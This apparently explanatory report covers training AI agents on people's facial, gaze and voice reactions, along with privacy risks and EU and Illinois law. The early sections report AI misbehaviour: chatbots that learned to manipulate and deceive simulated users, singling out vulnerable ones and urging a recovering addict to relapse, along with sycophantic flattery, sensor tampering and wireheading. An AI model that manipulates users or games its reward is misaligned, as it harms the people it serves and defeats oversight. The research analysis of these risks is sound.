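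Neither robot had much opportunity to exploit its reward in surprising ways, because each could only choose from a small set of jokes or encouraging behaviours that its designers had prepared. The simulated car with the smile bonus was similarly limited to five steering angles. These experiments therefore can't show that rewarding smiles is safe for agents that can freely choose what to say.

### Language models trained on approval

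Developers already train language models, which can say almost anything, on people's approval. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train chatbots on ratings from simulated users, which were other language models, in settings such as therapy-style conversations and booking assistance. The chatbots reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users to get better ratings. One encouraged a user recovering from addiction to take the drug again.

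When only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation, the chatbots learned to recognise them and behaved normally with everyone else. Such targeting is hard to notice. If the packing robot jokes over botched work only with the 2% of users who enjoy it most, the overall smile rate rises from 28% to 28.6% and satisfaction falls from 90% to 88.8%. Neither change would stand out, although those users get much worse service.

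Real users have encountered a milder problem. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become excessively flattering. The company later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had weakened the main reward that kept flattery in check.

The first result is weaker evidence about people because its users were simulated, and a language model playing a vulnerable person may give in too easily. Both cases also involve deliberate ratings rather than facial reactions, and some of the differences would make facial rewards more dangerous. People can refuse to rate a chatbot, but they can't easily stop themselves from reacting, and someone may smile at a joke before realising it was a distraction. A camera also provides a reaction every few seconds, so an agent would have many more chances to learn what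 works on a particular person.

However, facial expressions are noisier feedback than ratings, which slows down all learning, including learning to manipulate. If users' reactions mostly don't reflect what the agent did, it may never learn to manipulate them. This protection weakens as sensors improve and developers combine data from more users. The evidence from language models therefore makes it plausible that agents trained on facial expressions would learn to manipulate users, but it doesn't show how often this would happen or how much data it would take.

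### When people perform for the agent

Once people notice that an agent responds to their reactions, as users of the assistive robot in *Control Without Control* did, they can change their expressions to influence it.

Frowning deliberately can make the signal more reliable. Suppose a robot makes errors in 5% of moments, and a person spontaneously frowns after 40% of errors and in 5% of other moments. A frown then indicates an error about 30% of the time. If the person instead tries to frown clearly at errors and keep a straight face otherwise, they might frown after 90% of errors and in 1% of other moments. A frown would then indicate an error about 83% of the time.

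But a deliberate frown is explicit feedback, and pressing a button would take less effort. The software may also have trouble reading deliberate frowns. The programs in Hoque's study did much worse on natural expressions than on acted ones, and a model trained on natural reactions could do worse on acted ones.

People can hide or fake the reactions that an agent learns from. If a robot stops to ask a question after every grimace, a busy worker may learn to keep a straight face, and the robot will then miss reactions to real errors. Someone who feels sorry for the robot, as some women did for Kismet, may smile to encourage it, so a robot rewarded for smiles could learn to look hurt instead of improving its work. Employees might also feel obliged to look pleased with a machine their employer bought, especially if the employer can see the recordings.

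Researchers can't avoid this simply by keeping the purpose secret. People discover it by using the robot, and secrecy creates problems of consent. A model trained on people who didn't know their reactions mattered may therefore need new data once people find out.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to use reactions only as alarms, so that a grimace makes a robot pause and ask a question. The robot gets no reward for smiles, so training doesn't push it to cause them. This works only if alarms also stay out of the reward, because a robot that loses points for each alarm could learn to distract people or do careless work while they look away. A company that repeatedly keeps whichever software version causes the fewest alarms creates the same pressure more slowly.

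Another remedy is to check smiles against a later, deliberate judgement. Suppose the packing robot earns one point for a smile and k points if the user later reports being satisfied. Doing the job earns 0.28 + 0.9k on average, and joking earns 0.60 + 0.3k, so doing the job earns more once k exceeds about 0.53. If only one user in ten answers, and the robot gets no points from the rest, k must exceed about 5.3. The question also has to come late enough for the user to have opened the box.

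Deliberate judgements are vulnerable too. Relying on them resembles Hibbard's 2004 design, in which human agreement corrects the recogniser. Yudkowsky replied that the agent can then seek agreement instead of good results, which applies here too. The chatbots trained by Williams and colleagues sought high ratings in the same way. The researchers tried further safety training and a second model that filtered out harmful replies. These measures helped in some settings but backfired in others, leading to subtler manipulation.

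Designers can also treat a reaction as evidence of whether the work was good, without making it the goal. The EMPATHIC taxi learned from faces which objects to pursue and was not directly rewarded for smiles. *Affect-Aware Student Models for Robot Tutors* (2016) improved its model of children's knowledge by using their expressions as evidence of what they knew. A tutor can use that model to choose the next exercise. If the tutor were rewarded when the model's estimate was high, however, it would benefit from making the child look confident.

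An agent also misreads evidence when it ignores its own influence on that evidence. Suppose the packing robot has botched a job, leaving a 30% chance that the user is satisfied, and then tells a joke that makes 60% of users smile whether or not they are satisfied. A smile then gives no information about satisfaction, so the estimate should stay at 30%. A robot that assumed the usual smiling rates, 30% for satisfied users and 10% for others, would raise it to 56%. EMPATHIC's reaction mapping could make this error in a robot that jokes, because the mapping doesn't take the agent's action as input. Adding the action might make the mapping harder to transfer to new tasks.

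Keeping the sensor out of the agent's control prevents a cruder kind of cheating. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, describes a proof by Ring and Orseau that reinforcement learning agents will choose to alter their own observed reward if they can. A household robot might do this by pointing its camera at a smiling photograph. Developers can fix the camera in place, train a reward model on reactions they have already collected, and freeze that model while the agent learns. But a frozen model is not trained on tricks the agent may find later, which was Yudkowsky's complaint about the young machine. If developers update the model with new reactions, the agent's behaviour influences those reactions. They could limit this influence by collecting new reactions in small batches and inspecting the agent's behaviour before each update.

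Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, suggests that several reward signals might be harder to exploit than one, but this depends on the signals. A joke makes people smile, laugh and lean in at the same time, so adding voice and posture to facial expressions would do little to stop the packing robot from earning reward by joking. A photograph of the packed box would help more, because a joke can't change it.

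Hibbard's 2012 problem remains even with reliable sensors and careful questions, because an agent can make people easier to please. In the virtual dog experiment, people rated the same detour much higher when the dog had done worse before than when it had done better. An agent rewarded by such judgements could therefore gain by working badly at first and improving later. Checking the result directly, for example by counting the items in the box, avoids this because the count doesn't depend on what people expect. But many tasks can't be checked this way, and designers need people's reactions most for those tasks.

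## What do these recordings reveal, and can people consent to them?

Developers who train AI agents on people's reactions have to record eyes, faces, voices or movements. These recordings can also identify people and sometimes reveal things about them unrelated to the robot's work.

### Identifying people

Much of the evidence comes from virtual reality headsets, which track the head and hands and, in some models, the eyes and face. Nair, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users from Head & Hand Motion*, studied 55,541 players of a game in which people slice approaching blocks with virtual swords. After training on five minutes of movement per player, their software picked the right player out of the whole group 94% of the time from 100 seconds of new movement, and 73% of the time from ten seconds. Eight measurements, which mostly reflect height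 and arm length, carried enough information to tell about 4,000 people apart. The study covered only one game, and the software used information about the blocks as well as the players' movements.

Lohr, Proulx and Komogortsev (2024), in *Establishing a Baseline for Gaze-driven Authentication Performance in VR*, trained a network on the eye movements of 6,747 people and tested it on 2,455 others. Given 20 seconds of a person's eyes following a jumping dot, the best version failed to recognize the right person 2.4% of the time, at a setting that accepted a stranger once in 50,000 comparisons. This version used each eye's line of sight and the direction the eyeball pointed. The angle between these two directions differs from person to person, and eye trackers estimate it during calibration.

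Gaze data is much less useful for identifying someone in a crowd if it leaves out the eyeball's direction. In a comparison with shorter training, giving the network only the line of sight raised its rate of wrong rejections from 17.7% to 93.1%. At a looser setting, though, that version's rates of wrong rejections and wrong acceptances were each only 3.7%, which would usually be enough to tell four members of a household apart.

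Lohr and colleagues estimate that identification would fall to chance in a pool of about 148,000 people. This estimate is weak because it extends a falling square-root curve, which must eventually reach zero whatever the data, and because it comes from a network trained on fewer people. At the best version's error rates, a search through 148,000 people would return about three strangers and, 97.6% of the time, the right person. Someone who knew roughly where the target lived could probably pick them out of that list. But each person's two recordings were close together in time, and the researchers expect accuracy to fall over longer gaps.

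Facial movements can also identify people. In *BehaVR*, Jarin, Cui and colleagues (2023) recorded people using 20 commercial virtual reality apps. Facial expressions and body movements identified them better than gaze or hand movements, with up to 100% accuracy in many apps. The study was small, with about 400 recordings. If each person used every app once, about 20 people took part, and guessing would be right about 5% of the time. On apps missing from the training data, accuracy was 70–100% if the app resembled the training apps and 5–40% if it was a different kind.

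### Gender, health and other inferences

Eye tracking may also reveal age, ethnicity, body weight, personality, drug use, fears, sexual preferences and illness, according to *What Does Your Gaze Reveal About You?* (Kröger, Lutz and Müller, 2020). Researchers have tested few of these inferences as thoroughly as identification. *SoK* (Ibragimov, Vasina and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 papers on the privacy of headset motion data. In 62 of them, researchers tried to extract private information. They tried to recognise people in 49, infer health or physical condition in 8, and infer thoughts or emotions in 7.

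Many inferences from gaze also require knowing what the person was looking at. *A privacy-preserving approach to streaming eye-tracking data* (2021) describes research that estimated body weight from how people looked at pictures of foods with different calorie contents. A person can be identified from eye movements alone. Recordings for attention supervision contain both the gaze and the image, so they could support both kinds of inference. They would probably reveal more about someone looking around a kitchen than about an operator folding towels, because the task largely determines where the operator looks.

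The same paper reports that anxious people tend to watch for threats and depressed people tend to look less at pleasant things. These are average differences between groups, so they don't show that software could diagnose an individual from an afternoon with a robot.

The evidence that recordings reveal gender is stronger for voices than for gaze. In *Identity by Design, Demographics by Accident*, Khan, Nilackshan and colleagues (2026) used software to infer gender from the compact codes that recognition systems store for each user. It was correct 86% or 95% of the time for voices, depending on the system, and 57% to 78% of the time for gaze. The lowest gaze result is no better than always answering "male", since 55 of the 96 people in that dataset were men.

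### Agreeing to something you can't control

People who agree to be recorded can't fully control what the recording reveals. They can choose their words, but they have limited voluntary control over their eye movements, according to *REFLECTing SPERET* (2025). They also can't foresee every later use of the recording. Ibragimov and colleagues explain that the same data and learning method can often predict something new once the labels change, for example from each person's identity to their gender. A developer could relabel recordings that people provided to help a robot notice its mistakes, and use them to predict something else about those people.

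Companies often explain little about the sensor data they collect. Jarin and colleagues looked for the privacy policies of 100 popular virtual reality games in May 2023. Only 60 had one, and only 10 of those policies discussed sensor data.

A full explanation can change the reactions researchers want to record, which gives them another reason to say little. The Robotaxi observers did not receive a full explanation. In *The Impact of Humanoid Affect Expression on Human Behavior* (2018), people played a game against a robot that either encouraged or discouraged them. The consent form mentioned video and audio recording, but the researchers didn't tell participants that the study would measure their mood or examine their reactions to the robot.

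Researchers can partly make up for this by debriefing people afterwards, explaining the purpose and letting them withdraw the recording. This works for a single laboratory session, but a household robot has no obvious last session, and its users may find out how it uses their reactions long before anyone tells them. Deleting a recording also doesn't undo its effect on a network that has already trained on it.

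A company could instead explain everything at the start and accept that people will react differently. Their reactions might still be useful, since software read the NEMO museum visitors' faces slightly better when they believed their expressions would train the agent. But performing for an agent takes effort, and people might stop after a few weeks with a robot, which the museum sessions were too short to test.

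### Bystanders, workers, children and visitors

People who walk past a robot may never have agreed to be recorded. The coffee robot's researchers marked their recording zone with tape, but a robot that moves around a station or shop can't do that. It could let people opt out, but to recognise them next time it would have to store a record of their face or the way they walk. A safer rule is to record only people who approach the robot and agree on a screen, although others may still appear in the background. Experiments with "bystanders" don't always test this problem. For example, those in *Why the face?* were volunteers who answered flyers and gave consent.

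Video that shows a worker wincing at a robot arm also shows how often they look away and how they react when a supervisor walks past. The worker knows about the cameras but may not feel free to refuse them. If everyone else on the shift agrees, the person who refuses stands out. The employer could make refusal easier by keeping the recordings from managers and offering a version of the robot that relies on spoken reports instead. Spoken reports alone worked almost as well in the assembly test, so a worker who refused the cameras there would have lost little.

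A parent can consent to a tutoring robot recording a preschooler, but the child can't judge what months of recordings might reveal. Recordings that show when a child looked frustrated also show what the child found difficult. Autistic people look at faces less on average, so a school might mistake a child's habit of looking away from the robot for a sign of autism, although the recordings can't establish that. The robot could stop recording whenever the child turns away, which would give the child a simple way to refuse, but it would then miss some of the clearest signs of boredom.

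Visitors to a home may not know that an assistant is listening to their tone. The assistant could store voice codes for the people who live there and discard any speech that doesn't match. The better of the two voice systems in Khan and colleagues' study mistook one speaker for another in 0.9% of comparisons and failed to recognize the same speaker equally often. In a home with four residents, it would mistake a visitor for a resident about 3.6% of the time, and probably more often in a noisy kitchen. The assistant would also have to store codes that reveal the residents' identity and gender.

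### Processing data on the device

If a robot analyses faces on board and sends no video to the company, outsiders have less to steal or misuse. A robot that uses reactions only as alarms can also overwrite each recording after a few seconds, but one that learns from reactions has to keep examples at least until it has trained on them.

The robot's behaviour can still give information away. If an arm moves towards whatever its user looks at, everyone in the room can see what the user is looking at. A timestamped log of alarms can show a manager when a worker was unhappy. *EyeSpy* (2026) demonstrates a similar leak in headsets that save computing power by drawing fine detail only where the user is looking. An app with no access to the eye tracker can work out the user's gaze from measurements of the headset's performance.

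Local processing also requires people to trust the company that makes the device. Of the 50 papers on protection that Ibragimov and colleagues reviewed, only 3 tested methods that act before the sensors record anything, such as shoes that change how someone walks. These methods protect people from the manufacturer too, but they can be uncomfortable, and blocking an eye tracker also removes the feedback the agent would learn from.

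### Deleting the video

A developer can delete the video and keep only the action units or gaze points. This removes the picture of the face but leaves its movements, which Jarin and colleagues used to identify people. *Micro-Expression-Aware Avatar Fingerprinting via Inter-Frame Feature Differencing* (2026) describes other studies that recognised people from facial motion alone, including motion copied onto a neutral animated head.

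Vimalkanth and Mitra (2026), in *Lensless Gaze Is Not Private by Default*, measured how much identity remains at different stages of eye tracking. They simulated a camera without a lens, whose images look meaningless to people, and trained software to recognise 36 people from each kind of data:

| Data available | Correct identifications |
|---|---|
| Ordinary image of the eye | 97.7% |
| Unreadable image from the lensless camera | 96.7% |
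| Gaze direction | 72.6% |
| Gaze direction, rounded to one of 128 zones | 38.1% |
| None (guessing) | 2.8% |

These figures may exaggerate how well the eyes themselves identify people. Six numbers describing the eye's position in the image and the image's brightness were enough for 95.5% accuracy, so the software could have relied on how the headset sat during that session. Each person's recordings all came from a single sequence, so the study doesn't show whether the software would recognise them another day.

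Rounding helped and increased the average gaze error only from 7.1 to 7.4 degrees. But the original estimate was already off by about 7.5 centimetres on a screen 60 centimetres away. A system that needs to tell whether someone is looking at a cup's handle or its rim would lose much more from rounding.

Developers can also try to remove identity from the video itself. Xu, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues (2024), in *Facial Expression Recognition with Controlled Privacy Preservation and Feature Compensation*, processed recordings of actors so that software still classified 78.8% of expressions correctly while, by their measure, only 2% of the identity information leaked. This is promising, but people's reactions to robots are less clear than actors' posed expressions, and a stronger recognition system might recover more of the identity information.

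### Adding noise

Differential privacy adds random noise in a way that limits what anyone can learn from the result. *Privacy-Aware Eye Tracking Using Differential Privacy* (2018) introduced the method to eye tracking. In one version, the system must satisfy, for every possible output and every pair of people,

P(output | Ana) ≤ e^ε · P(output | Ben).

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. With ε = 1, one output can multiply the odds that the person is Ana by at most 2.7. If she and Ben were equally likely before, the probability that it is Ana can rise from 50% to at most 73%. The protection weakens with each output, and after ten the limit on the odds is e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to one. Real attacks usually fall well short of this limit, but a robot that observes someone all day would need much more noise to keep the guarantee strong.

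Noise also makes gaze data less precise. A researcher interviewed by Ulm University said that no single method guarantees privacy in every use of eye tracking. Attention supervision may tolerate more noise than choosing an object by gaze, because it adds up gaze over large image patches. For example, GazeAct improved robot policies even though its gaze positions were only approximate in some camera views.

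Protecting one signal is not enough if others remain exposed. In a test with 38 people, *Exploring the Uncoordinated Privacy Protections of Eye Tracking and VR Motion Data* (2024) found that combining signals made people easier to recognize when only some of the signals were protected. A robot that adds noise to gaze data but records head movements accurately may therefore protect people less than its designers expect.

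### Storing no personal model

A robot that stores no model of each user has less personal data to leak, but it may also interpret their reactions less accurately. Even a simple baseline reveals something about the user. The speech software in the "okay" example needs the speaker's average pitch, which often indicates gender. A gaze tracker needs calibration data, and in Lohr and colleagues' test, the angle between the eye's two directions was enough to verify people's identities with an error rate of 0.27%.

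One compromise is to keep the baseline on the device and send only differences from it, such as z-scores. The company then doesn't receive the speaker's average pitch, although the timing and pattern of the speech could still identify them. The owner can also delete the baseline before selling the robot.

Developers can also remove particular information from a personal model. In Khan and colleagues' tests, one method cut gender inference from voice codes from 86% to 52%, while the recognition error rose only from 0.90% to 0.97%. Gender was harder to remove from gaze codes, and on one dataset the best method that kept recognition accurate reduced gender inference only from 78% to 70%. These methods remove only attributes chosen in advance, so they don't protect against inferences that nobody thought to test.

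### How people feel about it

There appears to be little survey data on how people feel about robots that read their reactions. The closest evidence concerns facial recognition, which identifies people but doesn't interpret their feelings. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) reports a 2019 online survey in which 67% of respondents in China accepted the technology, compared with 50% in the United States, 48% in Britain and 38% in Germany. Attitudes may have changed since then, and people may feel differently about a robot in their kitchen than about a camera in the street.

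The review also describes research on government uses of facial recognition, in which people cared most about security, accuracy and privacy and least about convenience. If people feel the same way about robots, saving them a button press may not be a persuasive reason to record their faces. Participants in robot experiments have been more relaxed about being recorded, but they had volunteered, and most took part for only an hour.

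## What does the law allow?

Whether a developer may use people's reactions depends mainly on what the software infers from those reactions, where people use the software and whether it identifies anyone. The European Union's AI Act focuses on the inference and the setting. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and an Illinois law on biometric privacy focus on the recordings, and their strictest rules cover data that identify people. A company that sells the same robot in Berlin and Chicago has to follow all three laws.

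### The AI Act's rules and dates

Three of the AI Act's rules matter most for emotion recognition systems, which Article 3 defines as those that identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from biometric data:

| Rule | Effect | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5 | Bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons | 2 February 2025 |
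| Article 50 | Requires organisations that use emotion recognition to tell the people exposed to it | 2 August 2026 |
| Annex III | Lists emotion recognition as high-risk wherever the ban doesn't apply | 2 December 2027 |

The EU's duties for high-risk AI include risk management, human oversight and registration in an EU database, according to Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026). They would have started on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives a later date, 2 August 2028, for high-risk AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules.

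The duty to inform falls on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), deployers must inform everyone exposed to the system, including children, no later than the first exposure. For example, a pop-up before a computer game could tell players that the game records their faces to capture their emotions. The duty also applies if software analyses the recordings later. The AI Act doesn't require the notice to give the reason for the analysis, but data protection law does. A notice doesn't make a banned system legal, and a company that breaks the Article 5 ban can face a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover.

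It's less certain whether every permitted system that reads emotions is high-risk. The European Commission's transparency guidelines describe them all as high-risk, but the Act exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, published in May 2026, treat smartwatch software that detects feelings from signals such as heart rate as high-risk, according to heise online's *Brussels Orders Algorithms*. A robot that infers feelings from faces therefore probably can't count on the exemption.

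### Detecting a smile and inferring happiness

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) distinguish between detecting an expression and inferring an emotion from it. Software that counts how often a newsreader smiles at the camera does not recognise emotions unless it also concludes that the newsreader is happy. The same distinction applies to frowns, gestures and raised voices. Pain and tiredness don't count as emotions, so software may warn a driver who looks exhausted.

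The law therefore seems to permit the facial action units that many of the experiments use, as long as nobody uses them to infer a feeling. It does not permit the emotion labels that OpenFace 3.0 produces from the same video.

It is less clear whether the ban covers reaction mapping. The EMPATHIC model predicted rewards and never named an emotion, so its developers could argue that it infers what happened in the game. A regulator could reply that it does so by inferring whether the observer is pleased. The Act lists satisfaction as an emotion, and the European Commission warns companies not to avoid the ban by relabelling an emotion as an attitude. The regulator's argument seems stronger for the can-sorting test, where the researchers reduced the output to a score for how positive a reaction looked, than for a detector that reports only that a robot has dropped a box.

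The definition of an emotion recognition system also covers intentions. The European Commission counts eye tracking as a source of biometric data, so a robot arm that predicts from gaze which cup a person wants could qualify, although it infers no emotion. Unlike the definition, the ban in Article 5 mentions only emotions, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out, but the Commission reads it as covering intentions too.

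Taken literally, that reading would stop a factory from using a robot that predicts from a worker's gaze which part they will reach for next. Legislators probably didn't want this. The reading also conflicts with one of the Commission's own examples, which allows a university to track students' eyes during an online exam to detect cheating, because the software doesn't infer emotions. An article in EUobserver criticises the Act for not using one consistent meaning of emotion recognition.

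Even the meaning of "biometric data" is open to dispute. The European Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices note that the AI Act's definition, unlike the GDPR's, doesn't require the data to identify anyone. But the Act's *Recital 14*, an explanatory passage, says the term should be interpreted in light of the GDPR's definition. If a court gave the recital more weight, a system that uses only coarse gaze points might fall outside the emotion rules. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle these questions definitively.

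### Work, school and the exceptions

The European Commission counts warehouses, shops, cars and virtual workspaces as workplaces, and it applies the ban to contractors, volunteers and job applicants as well as employees. The ban stops a call centre from tracking its employees' anger through their voices, but not from tracking its customers' anger.

In education, the ban covers public and private institutions and pupils of any age. A school would therefore probably break it by adopting the language tutor by Gordon and colleagues, which used children's expressions to estimate how pleasant their feelings were. A family could use a similar app at home, as long as no school required it.

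The exceptions are narrow. The medical exception covers therapeutic uses of certified medical devices and support for autistic employees or students, but not general monitoring of stress or wellbeing. The safety exception protects life and health, not property. Even then, an employer must show that the system is strictly necessary and that no less intrusive method would work. Member states may also pass stricter laws to protect workers.

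### When the GDPR treats reactions as sensitive

The GDPR covers any information about an identifiable person, which includes almost every recording of someone's face, voice or gaze. A company needs a legal ground and a specific purpose to use such data. To use special-category data, it normally also needs explicit consent or another listed exception.

Biometric data count as a special category only if the company uses them to identify a particular person. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) quote the GDPR's list, which also includes data about health, ethnic origin and sex life. The same recording can therefore move from one category to another when its use changes:

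| What the software does | GDPR | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Measures how far the lip corners rise | Ordinary personal data | Not emotion recognition |
| Concludes that the person is amused | Usually ordinary personal data | Emotion recognition |
| Recognises which resident is speaking | Special-category biometric data | Not emotion recognition |
| Sorts people by signs of illness in how they walk | Special-category health data | High-risk biometric categorisation |

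Software can often identify people from their movements or gaze, as the headset studies showed, but that alone doesn't make a recording special-category data. If a developer later relabels the recordings to predict depression, they become special-category data used for a new purpose, which the original consent wouldn't cover.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that a system that avoids the AI Act's ban can still break the GDPR. In 2022, before the AI Act existed, Hungary's data protection authority fined a bank 250 million forints over software that analysed customers' emotions in recorded service calls.

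### Illinois and other American states

Illinois's biometric law (Illinois General Assembly, 2008) covers only retina and iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of hand or face geometry. It excludes photographs and doesn't mention emotions, gaze points or tone of voice. The law applies to private companies and organisations, whatever they want the data for, but not to state or local government agencies.

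The *Biometric Information Privacy Act* requires three steps before a company collects an identifier:

1. It tells the person in writing that it is collecting or storing the identifier.
2. It states in writing the specific purpose and how long it will keep and use the data.
3. It obtains a written release from the person or their legal representative.

A release can be a condition of employment, whereas European regulators doubt that workers can freely consent to something their employer wants.

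Whether Illinois's biometric privacy law covers reaction-reading software depends on what counts as a scan of face geometry. Software that measures action units first locates points on the face, which might count as such a scan. But in *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court in California held that the law doesn't cover a numerical summary of a face if it can't identify anyone. That reasoning would probably protect a system that measures a frown and then deletes the video. Illinois state courts don't have to follow the ruling, so a cautious company would still ask for a release.

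Anyone aggrieved by a violation can sue without waiting for a regulator, under the section reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Right of action* (2026). The law set damages at $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or the actual loss if that is higher. In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled, in a case against Six Flags, that people can sue without showing harm beyond the violation itself.

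In a 2023 case against the restaurant chain White Castle, the same court ruled that every scan is a separate violation. Under that ruling, a company that negligently scanned the faces of 200 workers on each of 250 working days could owe up to $50 million. The Illinois General Assembly responded with *Public Act 103-0769*, which took effect in August 2024. Each person can now recover only once for repeated scans by the same method, which would cut that maximum to $200,000. The amendment also allows people to sign a release electronically.

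Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024. California's definition covers measurements of nervous system activity but excludes information inferred from other kinds of data. It would therefore cover the brain recordings that some researchers use to train agents, but not a mood inferred from camera footage.

### A laboratory study with consent

Suppose a European university repeats the Robotaxi experiment, filming 40 volunteers and training a reaction mapping on their faces.

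The AI Act probably doesn't apply, because it excludes systems that researchers develop and use solely for scientific research. Its ban on inferring emotions in education therefore wouldn't stop the study even if the volunteers were students. The exclusion ends if the university starts using the software to check whether students pay attention in lectures.

The GDPR still applies, because the videos show identifiable people. The volunteers' consent has to cover the actual purpose. The original Robotaxi wording, that the researchers were recording reactions "for research purposes", might be too vague, especially if the university wants to share the videos with a robot company. The university would also need explicit consent, or another exception, to use the recordings to recognise individual volunteers.

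In Illinois, the answer would depend partly on who runs the laboratory, because the law applies to private entities, which include companies but not state universities. The law's exclusion for scientific testing covers only biological samples, such as blood. If a company's software made face scans that could identify people, the company would need the written release before recording began, rather than at a debriefing afterwards.

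A trial outside the laboratory is harder to classify. The AI Act also exempts testing before a product reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. In the European Commission's example, a city that recruits volunteers to test facial recognition in the streets during carnival has to comply with the Act. A company that tested a coffee robot in a university hallway would probably have to comply too. Researchers who ran the same trial purely for science could rely on the research exclusion. If the company and the researchers ran it together, a national authority would have to decide whether it counted as product testing or research.

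### A warehouse robot that pauses when a worker grimaces

Suppose a robot packs boxes beside a worker in a European warehouse. A camera watches the worker's face, and the robot stops and asks a question after a grimace. An employer could work through the rules like this:

1. **Is it a workplace?** Yes, so the Article 5 ban could apply.
2. **Does the software infer an emotion?** If it only detects lowered brows and a tightened mouth, the employer can argue that it doesn't. If it labels the worker frustrated or dissatisfied, it does. A trained detector that outputs "reaction to an error" lies between the two, and a regulator might ask what the training labels represented.
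3. **Does the safety exception apply?** It could if the grimace helps the robot avoid crushing a hand, provided that a stop button or a contact sensor wouldn't protect the worker as well. It wouldn't apply if the robot only wants to know whether it has put a jar in the wrong box. A grimace that shows pain is a different matter, because pain isn't an emotion under the Act.
4. **What happens to the data?** If the robot stores a log of grimaces and a manager uses it to find unhappy workers, the employer is inferring emotions, whatever the robot's designers intended.
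5. **What other rules remain?** The employer still needs a legal ground under the GDPR and may have to consult the workers' representatives. If the system infers emotions under the safety exception, the employer also has to inform the workers, and the high-risk duties follow in December 2027.

The second step is the weakest point in the employer's case. A robot that pauses after spoken complaints would be legally safer if it used only the words. The European Commission doesn't treat text analysis as emotion recognition, because written words aren't biometric data. The national market surveillance authority would first decide whether the grimace detector breaks the ban. The employer could appeal to a national court, which could refer the question to the Court of Justice.

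### A home assistant that trains on the user's tone

Suppose a company's voice assistant records people's tone of voice after each answer and uses it as a training reward. The ban doesn't apply to ordinary home use, but it could apply if an employer gave the assistant to people working from home, because the Commission counts virtual workplaces as workplaces.

The Act exempts purely personal use, so a user at home has no duties under it, but the company does. In the European Commission's example, an autistic person who uses an emotion recognition system privately is exempt, though its maker still has to meet the high-risk requirements. A system that measures only loudness might not qualify as emotion recognition, but one that learns to score how pleased people sound probably would.

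It's less clear who has to tell the household about the analysis. The deployer has this duty, and a private user isn't a deployer. The company probably becomes one when it analyses customers' voices to train its model, because the European Commission ties that role to deciding why and how to use a system. It would then have to inform visitors and children too. A spoken notice might reach them, unlike a message in the account holder's app.

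Training on tone could also teach the assistant to manipulate people. Article 5 separately bans manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A technique can be banned for its effect as well as its objective. An assistant that flatters its users probably wouldn't meet the threshold, but one might if it encouraged a recovering addict to take drugs, as a chatbot did in the experiment with simulated users.

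Under the GDPR, answering a question and training a model are different purposes, so consent to one doesn't automatically cover the other. If a user withdraws consent, the company has to stop using their recordings. Whether it also has to retrain a model already trained on them is disputed, and data protection authorities and courts would have to decide.

Using residents' voice codes to filter out visitors' speech can create a new legal problem. The codes identify people, so they are special-category data in Europe and probably voiceprints in Illinois, where each resident would have to sign a release. The assistant would also have to make a code from a visitor's voice to tell that the person wasn't a resident, and the visitor wouldn't have signed a release. An assistant that doesn't check who is speaking avoids this problem, but it also trains on visitors.
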